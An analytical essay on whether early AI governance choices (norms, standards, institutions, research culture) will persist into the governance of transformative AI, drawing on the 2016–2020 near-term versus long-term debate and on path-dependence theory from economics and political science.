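# Do Today's AI Governance Choices Shape How Advanced AI Is Governed?

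## What was the dispute over near-term and long-term AI?

AI governance is the set of processes by which people make and carry out decisions about artificial intelligence. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, counts norms, policies, institutions and laws among those processes. He also uses the term in a normative sense, to mean processes that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. In the descriptive sense, a court system governs AI, even if it does so badly, when it decides whether judges may consult a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and whether defendants may see how the program works.

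From about 2016 to 2020, people working on AI governance argued over whether to focus on near-term or long-term concerns. Near-term concerns are harms from present systems, such as a biased risk score. Long-term concerns are risks from much more capable future systems, including the loss of human control over them. Between 2018 and 2020, several authors tried to connect the two, arguing that the rules and habits being formed at the time would carry over into the governance of far more powerful systems, so even someone who cared only about the distant future had reason to care about present policy.

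### The two camps

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and traced the split to the early decades of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When human-level AI did not arrive by the time its early enthusiasts expected, most researchers turned to programs for particular tasks. Baum quotes Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, on AI researchers' fear that pursuing human-level AI would "risk losing our respectability". Then deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to succeed commercially. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far more intelligent than people might cause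 a catastrophe. Celebrities took up the worry, and the presentists pushed back.

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, was among the bluntest critics of warnings about superintelligence. In the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016), she called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She wrote that the warnings had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences while engineers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see.

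Later that year Crawford and Calo (2016) set out the evidence in the journal *Nature*. The news organisation ProPublica had found that risk-scoring algorithms widely used by judges wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. A hospital case better shows how such errors arise. A machine-learning system, trained on past records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had been sending asthma patients automatically to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as having needed further care, and the system scored them as low risk. Crawford and Calo complained that there were no agreed methods for assessing how such systems affect whole populations over time. The harms they describe are well documented, but for the separate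 charge that hypothetical scenarios distract attention from these harms, they offer only the observation that such scenarios had dominated public debate.

Some people wanted to talk about the present for reasons other than Crawford's concern about discrimination. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody could work productively on overpopulation before anyone had set foot on the planet. Another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. When 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", he concluded that few experts saw a threat.

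Dafoe and Russell answered in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in his survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey but was still worried. He and Dafoe argued that a distant danger can deserve work now, and gave climate change as an example.

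That reply shows that the long-term concern does not depend on short forecasts, but not that it should outrank Crawford's. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that it should in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and held that the gap between the best and worst outcomes more than made up for the uncertainty. By ordinary expected-value reasoning, a problem with a one-in-ten chance of arising deserves as much attention as a certain one if it would matter ten times as much, and Karnofsky thought the stakes were higher than that.

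Both inputs are uncertain. The 10% was Karnofsky's own judgement, which he said rested largely on undocumented conversations, and he admitted that work on so remote a technology "could easily be futile". If the chance of making any difference is tiny, the expected benefit may be very small even when the stakes are large, and here Ng's objection applies even if Etzioni's does not. Karnofsky answered that useful technical and policy work was already available, and that funders could support the slow growth of a field whose members might be needed later.

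Baum noticed an irony in the dispute. Many people oppose racial bias because they think all lives count equally. Others apply the same principle to future lives, which could be vastly more numerous, and so set present bias aside to focus on threats to the future as a whole.

### What the labels ran together

By 2020 some researchers thought that the labels themselves were part of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four separate things:

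- how capable the AI systems in question are;
- how far off the effects on society lie;
- how certain and well understood those effects are;
- how extreme they would be.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a person can combine them in any way. Crawford prioritizes harms she can document, while Karnofsky prioritizes the harms that would be worst. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this tension between certainty and extremity was perhaps a central cause of the divide, and that much of the disagreement over advanced AI depended on whether large advances in capability were possible any time soon.

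Separating the four also shows that neither camp had looked much at the lasting effects of systems that already exist. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked, for instance, whether data-intensive applications might be permanently changing expectations of privacy. The bridging claim of 2018–2020 is similar, but it concerns the lasting effects of present governance rather than present systems.

How plausible the claim looks depends partly on what sort of advanced AI one expects, and people in the long-term camp disagreed about that. Dafoe worked mainly on extreme risks, and his research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), opens by stating that focus. His later essay, *AI Governance* (2020), considers several possible futures. If a single superintelligent agent emerges rapidly, the groups building it matter most, along with their culture and safety expertise. If AI instead spreads through an economy, as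 steam power and electricity did, or develops into a varied population of systems and services, existing social institutions are much more likely to determine the outcome. Early choices about courts, markets or arms control would then matter more.

### Terms

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which may have no legal force. One began to form in 2019, when OpenAI, an AI company, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, though no law required it to. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) lists other groups that then withheld their own large models, including researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

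An institution is a body, or a settled set of rules, that outlasts the people who set it up. One example is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and other companies formed in September 2016 to improve public understanding of AI and develop shared standards. GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance* describes the usual difficulty with institutions, which is that they have to constrain what people do today and still leave room to adjust as circumstances change.

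A standard is a published technical or management specification that others can adopt or that a regulator can require them to meet. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses.

A research culture is a research community's habits of deciding what to study, publish, disclose and refuse. For example, AI researchers avoided long-term questions because they feared for their respectability.

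Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. One example in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a set of systems that could do, unaided and at similar cost, the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The definition does not require a humanlike mind, so a system that only sped up science could qualify if the speedup were large enough.

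A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-2 was a frontier model in early 2019 but would be far from qualifying now.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs, but OpenAI called its reading comprehension, translation and summarising "rudimentary". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by timing skilled people on software tasks and estimating how long a task can be, in human time, before a model fails half the time. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives its figures as two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In May 2026 METR's page *Task-Completion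 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly 29,000 times the GPT-2 figure, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 never took the newer set of tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some old models would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. The tasks also cover only software and machine-learning engineering, so they leave out most of what people do for a living. Still, people writing about near-term and long-term AI in 2018–2020 did so when the best public models could barely write coherently at length, and by 2026 such models could finish some jobs that take an engineer two working days.

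### Why the test is partial

The claim was about transformative AI, and people dispute whether that has arrived, partly because they understand the term differently. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered his organisation's definition misunderstood it. The dispute also arises because the definition describes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which nobody can confirm until it is well under way. A model that writes software for 16 hours may or may not be the start of such a change. Karnofsky's twenty-year window opened in 2016 and has ten years left.

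The closest available evidence for the bridging claim is the governance of frontier models, the most capable AI systems so far. Governments and companies began writing rules for them in earnest in 2023. If the norms and institutions of 2018–2020 shaped those rules, that gives the claim some support. But the rules might not hold under the conditions the long-term camp had in mind. Dafoe's 2018 agenda imagines a leading laboratory that realises it is between 6 and 24 months from superhuman ability in several strategic domains, such as cyber-operations, persuasion and AI research. A company that follows its testing policy when a new model threatens only its reputation might not follow it in that situation.

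The interval is also short. The eight years from 2018 to 2026 are long enough for a rule to survive a change of government or two, but the authors' claim was about decades.

Another difficulty is that some of the people involved in the early work are also involved now. In 2016 Karnofsky named Dario Amodei and Chris Olah among the technical advisers with whom he had most discussed how soon transformative AI might come, and Dafoe thanked both in his 2018 agenda. In 2021 they were among the founders of Anthropic, now one of the companies whose frontier models the new rules cover. If Anthropic's internal policies resemble what people in those circles wanted in 2018, the cause may simply be that people kept their opinions and gained influence. Early work would have mattered in that case, but this would not show that an institution had persisted, because an institution by definition has to outlast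 the people who set it up, and in 2026 many of those people were still in the field.

If an early principle had no effect on the rules for frontier models after six or eight years, while many of the people who wrote it were still active, it would be hard to believe that it will guide the governance of stranger systems twenty years later. People do sometimes revive an old rule when a crisis makes it useful. Evidence that the principle did affect those rules would be less informative about its long-term influence, because the step from present models to transformative ones may be larger than the step from GPT-2 to present models.

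## What did the authors of 2018–2020 claim?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which at two pages is the shortest statement of the bridging claim. Both worked at Cambridge, where ÓhÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the centre's website, a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had invited the paper.

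*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* argues that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to the short term, because the research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. It adds that people who work on present harms could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning. Only the first argument, which is the bridging claim, depends on the decisions of 2019 having lasting effects.

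"Could significantly affect" commits nobody to much, since almost any policy could. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, cites Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in support of something more definite. If developers adopt standards for explainable, secure and fail-safe AI, money may move away from opaque, insecure and unsafe methods, and long-term risks may fall as a result. Peter Cihon was a research affiliate of Dafoe's centre at Oxford, and his report contains the most detailed case from these years for acting early. Taken together with Baum's paper and with Dafoe's agenda and essay, it yields an argument in five steps:

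1. People are now choosing norms, institutions, standards and research habits for AI.
2. Some of these choices will last until AI is far more capable (persistence).
3. Some of the choices that last will bear on how people govern that AI (relevance).
4. People now can change those choices for the better (steering).
5. So people who care about the long term have reason to take part in present AI governance.

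The steps are a reconstruction. Each author argues for some of them and assumes others.

Cihon found that by January 2019 a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, was drafting reports on bias in AI systems and on the robustness of neural networks. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, had been writing standards on the ethics of autonomous systems since 2016. The American and Chinese governments had both named international AI standards as a priority.

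The next three steps are harder, partly because they have to hold for the same choice. A rule about risk scores in courts might last for fifty years but have nothing to do with a system that can run cyber-attacks. A company's promise to pause before building such a system would matter a great deal, but it might not last until the company is ready to build one. If a choice had an even chance of lasting, of being relevant and of being open to improvement, and those chances were independent, it would have a one-in-eight chance of meeting all three conditions. The argument can still hold at those odds if the stakes are high enough, but the authors needed to show that the same choices meet all three conditions, and for the most part they defended each condition separately.

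### What would last

Writers discussed different kinds of lasting early choices, and Baum focused on norms. He wanted to replace the dispute between presentists and futurists with a division between "intellectualists", who build AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who build it for the benefit of society. He thought making the societalist attitude normal across the field would be more effective than winning researchers over one at a time. He also advised starting with discrimination, military uses and the safety of medical AI and self-driving cars, because researchers already accepted that these mattered.

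Baum said a norm of caring about society among AI researchers would help in the long run in two ways. First, AI that is now long-term may one day be near-term, and if the norm is still in place, researchers who are used to caring about society will turn their attention to it. The second works sooner, because people who start thinking about the ethics of their work may come to think about future generations. Baum said many of the futurists became futurists this way.

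Baum's evidence that norms endure is a comparison with the norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and with the slow rise of a norm favouring interdisciplinary research at universities. All of these norms caught on, and he did not look for norms that faded, which a test of whether norms last would have to include. Acceptance of slavery was also a norm, and it lasted for thousands of years, so the same history suggests that bad norms can be durable too. Laws and courts also enforce the norm against slavery, but they would not enforce a professional attitude among computer scientists.

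In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe focused more on principles and mechanisms. He wanted to build the ones people will need later into today's arrangements, while the stakes are relatively low. His example is a commitment to share wealth. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1% chance of enormous profits in thirty years, and promises to give away $100 billion if they come. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that promise costs it about $230 million today. The loss in welfare is smaller still, because an extra $100 billion means less to someone already immensely rich. While nobody knows who will end up with the money, everyone has some reason to want the winner to share it. So people may be able to agree now on something that the eventual winner would reject later.

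This explains well why an early agreement could be easier to reach, but not why it would hold. If the profits do arrive, breaking the promise is worth the full $100 billion to the company, so the agreement then depends on whether anybody can enforce it. Dafoe's partial answer was that international cooperation often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties and ends in institutions with staff and powers. He named no case that went through the whole sequence, but Cihon gives one that covers part of it. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer gave governments a framework for the later Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

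Of the four accounts of persistence, Cihon's gives the most concrete mechanism and is the easiest to check. He argues that a standard lasts because other rules come to refer to it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges member states to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. European governments must draw on European or international standards when they buy things. Multinational companies require their suppliers to comply, and a company that has paid to comply in one country has an incentive to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that its competitors pay too. DuPont did this when American rules restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. If governments one day set up a special agency for AI, it could adopt existing standards, much as a treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO's product standards. Standards bodies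 also have procedures for revising their standards, so a standard can change while it remains in force.

Cihon also cited the spread of ISO 14001, a standard for managing environmental impact. By 2017 organisations in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates, although certifying a single facility can cost over $100,000. This shows that companies will bear real costs to meet a nominally voluntary standard. It is better evidence of how far a standard can spread than of how long it lasts, and Cihon added that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

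By 2020, Dafoe was describing research as a way to produce assets that later help someone, perhaps a general or a chief executive, make an important decision well. These assets include written answers, competent advisers, the advisers' connections, and the credibility that gets them a hearing. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written answers. For technical AI safety, he attributed a larger share of the value to the research itself, but still less than half. He called this the field-building model. The figures are his own estimates, and he headed a centre that trained such people, but the idea is plausible on its face. Under this model, governance work can still be useful in twenty years even if no rule survives, as long as some of the people are still working and somebody listens to them.

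That makes his version easier to satisfy than the others, and less distinctive. If a handful of people trained in 2018 are advising governments in 2030, present work will have mattered. A person could accept this and still think that the particular rules of 2018 were useful only as practice.

### Why it would matter for advanced AI

A policy can last and still be irrelevant once AI is much more capable. To address this, Baum took up a suggestion by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses that policymakers write laws in broader terms, since laws tend to fall behind technology. His example is an instruction to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society, which could remain relevant through major changes in the technology.

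A broad rule could last, but only by leaving everything to whoever interprets it. A company could release a dangerous model or withhold it, and claim to be following the rule either way. A narrower rule, such as a ban on a particular kind of data, gives clearer guidance but goes out of date sooner. Broad laws do sometimes work when courts or regulators build up detailed interpretations over the years, but then much depends on whether those courts or regulators will understand advanced AI.

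Baum made a better case for technical research. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about how AI systems could cause unintended harm, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper presents these harms as near-term problems, but Amodei thought the underlying problems were the same for much more advanced systems. As evidence, Baum cited the broad praise the paper had received, including from people in both camps. That praise shows that both camps liked the paper, but it doesn't answer the technical question of whether a method that keeps a cleaning robot from breaking vases will also restrain a far more capable system.

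Dafoe defended the relevance premise most fully. He wrote in 2018 that present and future governance problems "overlap extensively". He argued that an international coalition building advanced AI would need a binding commitment to the common good, a way for the public and leaders of its member countries to check that it is well run, and a way to convince outsiders that it does not threaten them. A company building AI today could benefit from all three. He listed three main differences between present and future problems: the range of people whose interests need representing, the possible need to compete in a wider military and economic contest, and the stakes.

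Those are large differences. Elsewhere in the same agenda, Dafoe explained that when being ahead brings big gains, competitors have strong incentives to sacrifice safety, transparency and accountability to improve their chances. If that is right, a commitment that works well while competition is mild may fail once the competition turns military, and the overlap will be smallest in the situation that worried him most. Dafoe did not resolve this problem in the agenda, but he did hedge. He described several near-term security problems, including autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyber-operations, as "lite" versions of the transformative ones, and said that engaging with them would be useful to the extent that the problems, or their solutions, are similar. He left it to later research to find out how similar they are.

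Cihon's concern is that the mechanisms that make standards last work better on some things than on others. He sorted standards by the incentives to follow them and by whether they apply to a product or to the process by which an organisation works. Everyone gains by following a "network" standard, such as the Wi-Fi protocol, so nobody needs policing. With an "enforced" standard, such as a limit on pollution, each company would rather let the others comply, so someone has to check.

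The standards that would matter most for dangerous AI are enforced process standards for how laboratories conduct research. Cihon wrote that standards for fundamental research had no precedent, and thought they were the least likely to appear without a concerted effort because basic research is so far removed from anything customers buy. The trade agreement does not cover them, since it applies only to products and the processes related to products. It also lets a government depart from an international standard when urgent safety or national security problems arise, provided that the government immediately gives notice and a justification. A government that believed its rivals were close to transformative AI could easily use this exception.

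Some of the drafts under way in 2019 still had a plausible connection to advanced AI. IEEE was drafting standards for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, and for defining levels of transparency. Cihon thought agreed measures of transparency could help with monitoring under a future agreement on advanced AI. This is probably the most promising kind of case for the relevance premise, because people who agree on little else can use the same method of measurement, and a government that later wants a strict rule will need to measure something. The case depends on the measure still working on systems very different from those of 2019.

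### Whether people could improve the choices

Baum's proposal depends on the assumption that researchers who try to benefit society tend to succeed. He stated this assumption openly and called it reasonable, but did not defend it further. It is less obvious for advanced AI than for something like medical device safety, where most people would grant it. People with good intentions can disagree about whether publishing an AI method makes the world safer or more dangerous, and when they do, some of them must be wrong.

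Baum also reported evidence that norms can be hard to change. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning the benefit to society, but he noted that scientists often treat the second as less important. So even the power to refuse funding has often failed to make scientists care about broader impacts, and advocates of a societalist norm in AI would usually have less leverage.

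Cihon's evidence is more practical. Standards committees expect people to argue on technical grounds, so a single expert can influence a standard in a way she rarely could a statute. He held that doing so successfully takes technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the committees work. The AI research community had the first two and lacked the others. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that fed into the joint ISO and IEC work, and none sat on the British one. With so few taking part, a newcomer could expect to make more difference. Cihon recommended joining these committees and the international one above them, which later produced ISO/IEC 42001.

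Cihon urged people to join AI standards committees early because of what had happened in mobile telecoms. Governments and companies had fought over several generations of standards, and by 5G the process was bitterly political. American officials opposed a foreign takeover of the chip company Qualcomm partly because they feared it would let China gain influence over 5G standards. AI committees were quieter in 2019, and Cihon thought people who joined sooner could help settle fair ground rules before the contest began. The 5G example may also show that joining early gives only limited influence. The firms that did well out of 5G had patents to protect and large teams to send to committees. If AI standards become valuable, such firms will arrive, and they may outvote the few safety researchers who got there first. Cihon also acknowledged that standards make an industry more efficient, which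 could speed up AI development and encourage a race. He expected safety standards, and the trust that comes from shared rules, to offset this, but he had no evidence on which effect would be larger.

It is also hard to know what to aim for. Technologies tend to be easiest to steer when people understand their effects least, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. Dafoe took this seriously enough in 2020 to predict that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". He compared the problem to controlling nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched what they would mean for world politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that some form of global control would be needed. But when governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern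 Europe and the negotiators' personalities. Dafoe concluded that the useful preparation is to have competent people ready who can get access to those in power.

This is in tension with his advice two years earlier to embed the right principles now. The two are compatible if a principle can be much vaguer than a plan. A company can commit to sharing extreme profits without knowing what technology will produce them, but nobody can say in advance which inspectors should visit which laboratories. Still, someone has to judge which principles will turn out to be crucial, and if plans fail because the details are unforeseeable, that judgement could fail too. The later advice seems safer, since an adviser can change her mind once the facts are known.

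Baum had already made a similar point about government. Legal scholars who wrote about driverless cars and military robots were learning how AI works, which he expected would prepare them for harder questions. He wanted AI experts in permanent government posts as well as on short fellowships. He knew companies pay much more but hoped a strong enough societalist norm would lead some people to take the lower salary.

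If the premises hold for some choices, people concerned with the long term have a reason to take part, but whether they should do so instead of other work is a separate question. A researcher who spends three years on a standards committee cannot spend them studying how to control advanced systems. Dafoe warned readers of the 2018 agenda not to expect strong advice on what to prioritise, and Baum was looking for activities that both camps could support without giving anything up. *Bridging the gap*, a later contribution to the same debate, similarly proposes borrowing from law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A privacy campaigner and someone worried about extinction could then back the same audit rule for different reasons.

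Such agreements are politically useful, but they weaken the case for long-term thinkers to spend time on the shared work. If the privacy campaigner would have won the audit rule anyway, her ally has added little. Dafoe told researchers to favour questions that others neglect. By that standard, Cihon's half-empty committees are a better place for a long-term thinker than a cause that already has plenty of supporters.

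### Lasting effects of present systems

Prunkl and Whittlestone made a different claim in the same debate. They placed research groups on a chart whose axes were two of their four dimensions, how advanced the AI is and how far off its effects are. They put the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. They showed Dafoe's centre as working on the distant effects of systems ranging from present to very advanced. They placed themselves where fairly ordinary systems have medium- to long-term effects, and said they worked there mainly because others had neglected it. They were also interested in how particular sectors might look in five to ten years, which both camps tended to skip.

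An argument about that part of the chart needs fewer premises. People are already deploying AI systems, so it still requires only that some of the effects last and that people can change them. Those effects don't have to affect advanced AI, because an unequal society that lasts for a century is bad whatever machines it has. Someone could therefore accept this claim and reject the bridging claim, or the reverse. Evidence that an ethical principle from 2019 was carried into a law on frontier models would support the bridging claim but have no bearing on this one.

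Prunkl and Whittlestone's other example, besides privacy, is inequality. They asked, as a question for researchers, how the injustices that present algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, but they did not describe how this would happen. That leaves them open to an objection from people who take "long-term" to mean centuries or more. A biased hiring program can damage careers, and perhaps the prospects of the applicants' children, but societies have changed their hiring practices many times, and it is hard to see what would stop them from doing so again. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant effects over several decades, the claim is much easier to believe, but it gives someone who thinks in millennia little reason to change priorities. Their examples do not show that present systems have very long-lasting effects, though they may still be right that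 hardly anyone had looked for such effects.

*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, a later Cambridge paper, goes a little further. It describes how algorithmic bias, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in much more extreme global inequality. Concentrated power could make the rest permanent, because people who hold it can block the reforms that would take it away. This is at least the outline of a mechanism, but it depends on AI causing mass unemployment or giving a few companies unusual power. By the time that happens, the systems responsible may no longer be the modest ones that Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about.

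Dafoe's 2020 essay suggests a way to connect the two claims. Social media, he wrote, has arguably made political communities more polarised and less able to agree on facts. If the leading democracies become worse at deliberating, they will be less likely to shape advanced AI competently when it arrives. On this account, a present system affects the governance of advanced AI even if no early rule or institution survives. Dafoe called such indirect causes existential risk factors, a term he took from the philosopher Toby Ord, and he compared working on them to preventing cancer by discouraging smoking. The comparison assumes that the link is about as well established as the one between smoking and cancer, though his use of "arguably" suggests he knew it was not.

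## Why would an early choice last?

Cihon explained how a standard can stay in use once other rules refer to it, but most people who made the bridging claim assumed that early choices last or argued from a few examples. By then, economists and political scientists had spent more than thirty years studying the subject under the name of path dependence. A process is path dependent if its long-run result depends on earlier steps as well as present conditions. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which it is very hard or impossible to leave the chosen course.

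The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technique, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix their choices. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes him to explain why it studies the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI as an early moment in AI governance. Baum and Cihon thought the early moment had come about five years before those hearings. Winner's remark cannot settle who is right, because that depends on how quickly choices become fixed, which varies with what is fixing them.

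### What makes a choice hard to undo

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of an early choice that lasted. Manufacturers in the 1870s adopted the QWERTY layout, probably to keep the machine's metal arms from jamming. Typists learned it, offices bought machines that typists could use, and new typists learned the layout they would find in offices, so it outlived the jamming problem. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a general theory of increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. He attributed this to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applied the idea to political institutions, where the people who gain from an institution can also use their power to protect it.

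An arrangement with high set-up costs tends to survive because replacing it means paying such costs again. In many countries, for example, today's workers pay for today's state pensions. If a government wants workers to save for themselves instead, one generation has to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. That makes it hard to win support for the change, even if later generations would prefer the new system.

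People also get better at whatever they practise. Judges in common-law countries such as England decide cases by following earlier decisions, and lawyers spend years learning those decisions, so they find it easier to build an argument on them than to start from scratch. But courts do overturn precedents, as Page (2006) notes in *Path Dependence*, so early decisions make some later ones more likely without determining them.

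Coordination matters when people need to make the same choice as others. A train cannot easily run from one railway to another if their gauges, the distances between the rails, differ. Britain's Parliament ended a "gauge war" between railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) attributes the spread of a single one largely to the Union's victory. Such a choice is hard for one company to undo alone but may be fairly easy for all of them to undo together. In 1886, railway companies across the American South moved thousands of miles of track to almost the standard gauge in about two days.

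Expectations can keep an arrangement going even if nobody planned it. Page takes an example from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal gave Americans public pensions but not public health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped companies from raising pay but not from adding benefits, so companies that needed workers offered them health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, which pushed more employers to offer it, and the health-care system that developed catered to companies rather than individuals.

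The United Nations Security Council is a clear example of entrenched power. In 1945 the main victors of the Second World War gave themselves five permanent seats, each with a veto. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five, so any of them can block a reform that would reduce its own power. A company with a seat on a committee that writes AI rules can similarly use its position to resist changes that would weaken it, though it seldom has a veto.

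Jedlička thinks it is clear that early governance decisions will shape the course of AI, and cites coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines as reasons. His examples of early decisions are mostly about products, such as whether a developer lets others download a model or offers it only as a service. These examples make lasting effects plausible, but they don't show how common such effects are.

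Increasing returns do not guarantee that an early lead lasts. About a century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper to produce and gained larger supply networks as more people bought them, and electric cars outsold petrol cars at first. But most Americans lived in the countryside, and a farmer could carry petrol home in a can. Page thinks the petrol engine would probably win almost every time if history ran again a million times. An option with much stronger increasing returns than its rivals tends to win even if it starts behind.

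Page also argues, less intuitively, that a choice locks people in mainly because it damages the alternatives. Suppose a salesman keeps visiting the same five people and offers them one of two keyboards, chosen at random, for $5. The keenest buyer values either keyboard at $10, the next at $8, and so on down to $2. If each sale adds $2 to the value of that type for everyone, an early sale may lead to more sales of the same type, but it takes nothing away from the other, and everybody eventually owns both. If each sale instead takes $2 off the value of the rival type, the order of sales changes the final result. When the three keenest buyers all start with QWERTY, nobody ever buys the rival. When the keenest buys QWERTY and the next keenest buys the rival, the rival can end up with two owners and QWERTY with one.

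Choosing one option makes others harder to pursue when people have limited money, time, space or attention. A code on biased algorithms does not directly stop a government from writing another on AI-enabled cyber-attacks, but it might do so indirectly if it uses up the staff and political attention that the second code would need, or if officials conclude that they have already dealt with AI. Someone who claims that a 2019 choice closed off later options should be able to say what it used up.

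### Short-run and long-run effects of history

Page calls a process outcome dependent if what happens next depends on what happened before, and equilibrium dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse.

In early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it before, yet over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. The settlement of the American West may have been similar. Which regions filled up first depended on whether trappers, farmers or gold miners went first, but Page thinks people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike.

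The ergodic theorem, a result from probability theory, gives conditions under which history doesn't matter in the long run. Suppose a process has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely that is. Then it has only one long-run distribution, whatever happened at the start. In a later paper also called *Path Dependence*, Paul David describes path-dependent random processes as "non-ergodic", meaning that their long-run distribution can depend on what happened early on.

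The third condition seems to hold for most political choices. Legislatures can repeal laws and companies can rewrite policies, so a country can usually get back to where it was, even if it seldom does. The exceptions are outcomes like human extinction or a government that nobody can remove. But the bridging claim only needs an early choice to still matter when people are deciding how to govern transformative AI. Page notes that some processes take so long to settle down that their equilibrium is a meaningless prediction. A rule whose influence fades over a century would still have most of that influence after twenty years, so outcome dependence can be enough if it fades slowly. How slowly it fades is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between, say, a treaty and a company's publication policy.

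### Three urns

Page and others explain these ideas with coloured balls in an urn. The best-known version, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Page suggests thinking of the colours as types of institution that a society adds over time, such as market-based and bureaucratic ones.

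If the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*, the next draw is red with probability *r/n*, which makes *r* + 1 red balls out of *n* + 1. Otherwise there are still *r* red balls out of *n* + 1. The expected red share after the draw is

(*r/n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r/n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r/n*,

the same as before it. So at every stage, the best estimate of the final red share is the present share.

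Before the first draw, the estimate is 1/2. If the first ball is red, two of the three balls in the urn are then red and the estimate rises to 2/3. If it is blue, the estimate falls to 1/3. The first draw therefore makes a difference of 1/3. By the tenth draw the urn holds 11 balls, so a red draw leaves one more red ball out of 12 than a blue draw would, a difference of only 1/12.

The first draw permanently changes the expected share, but it doesn't determine the final share. Before any draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the first draw is red, red still has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the minority.

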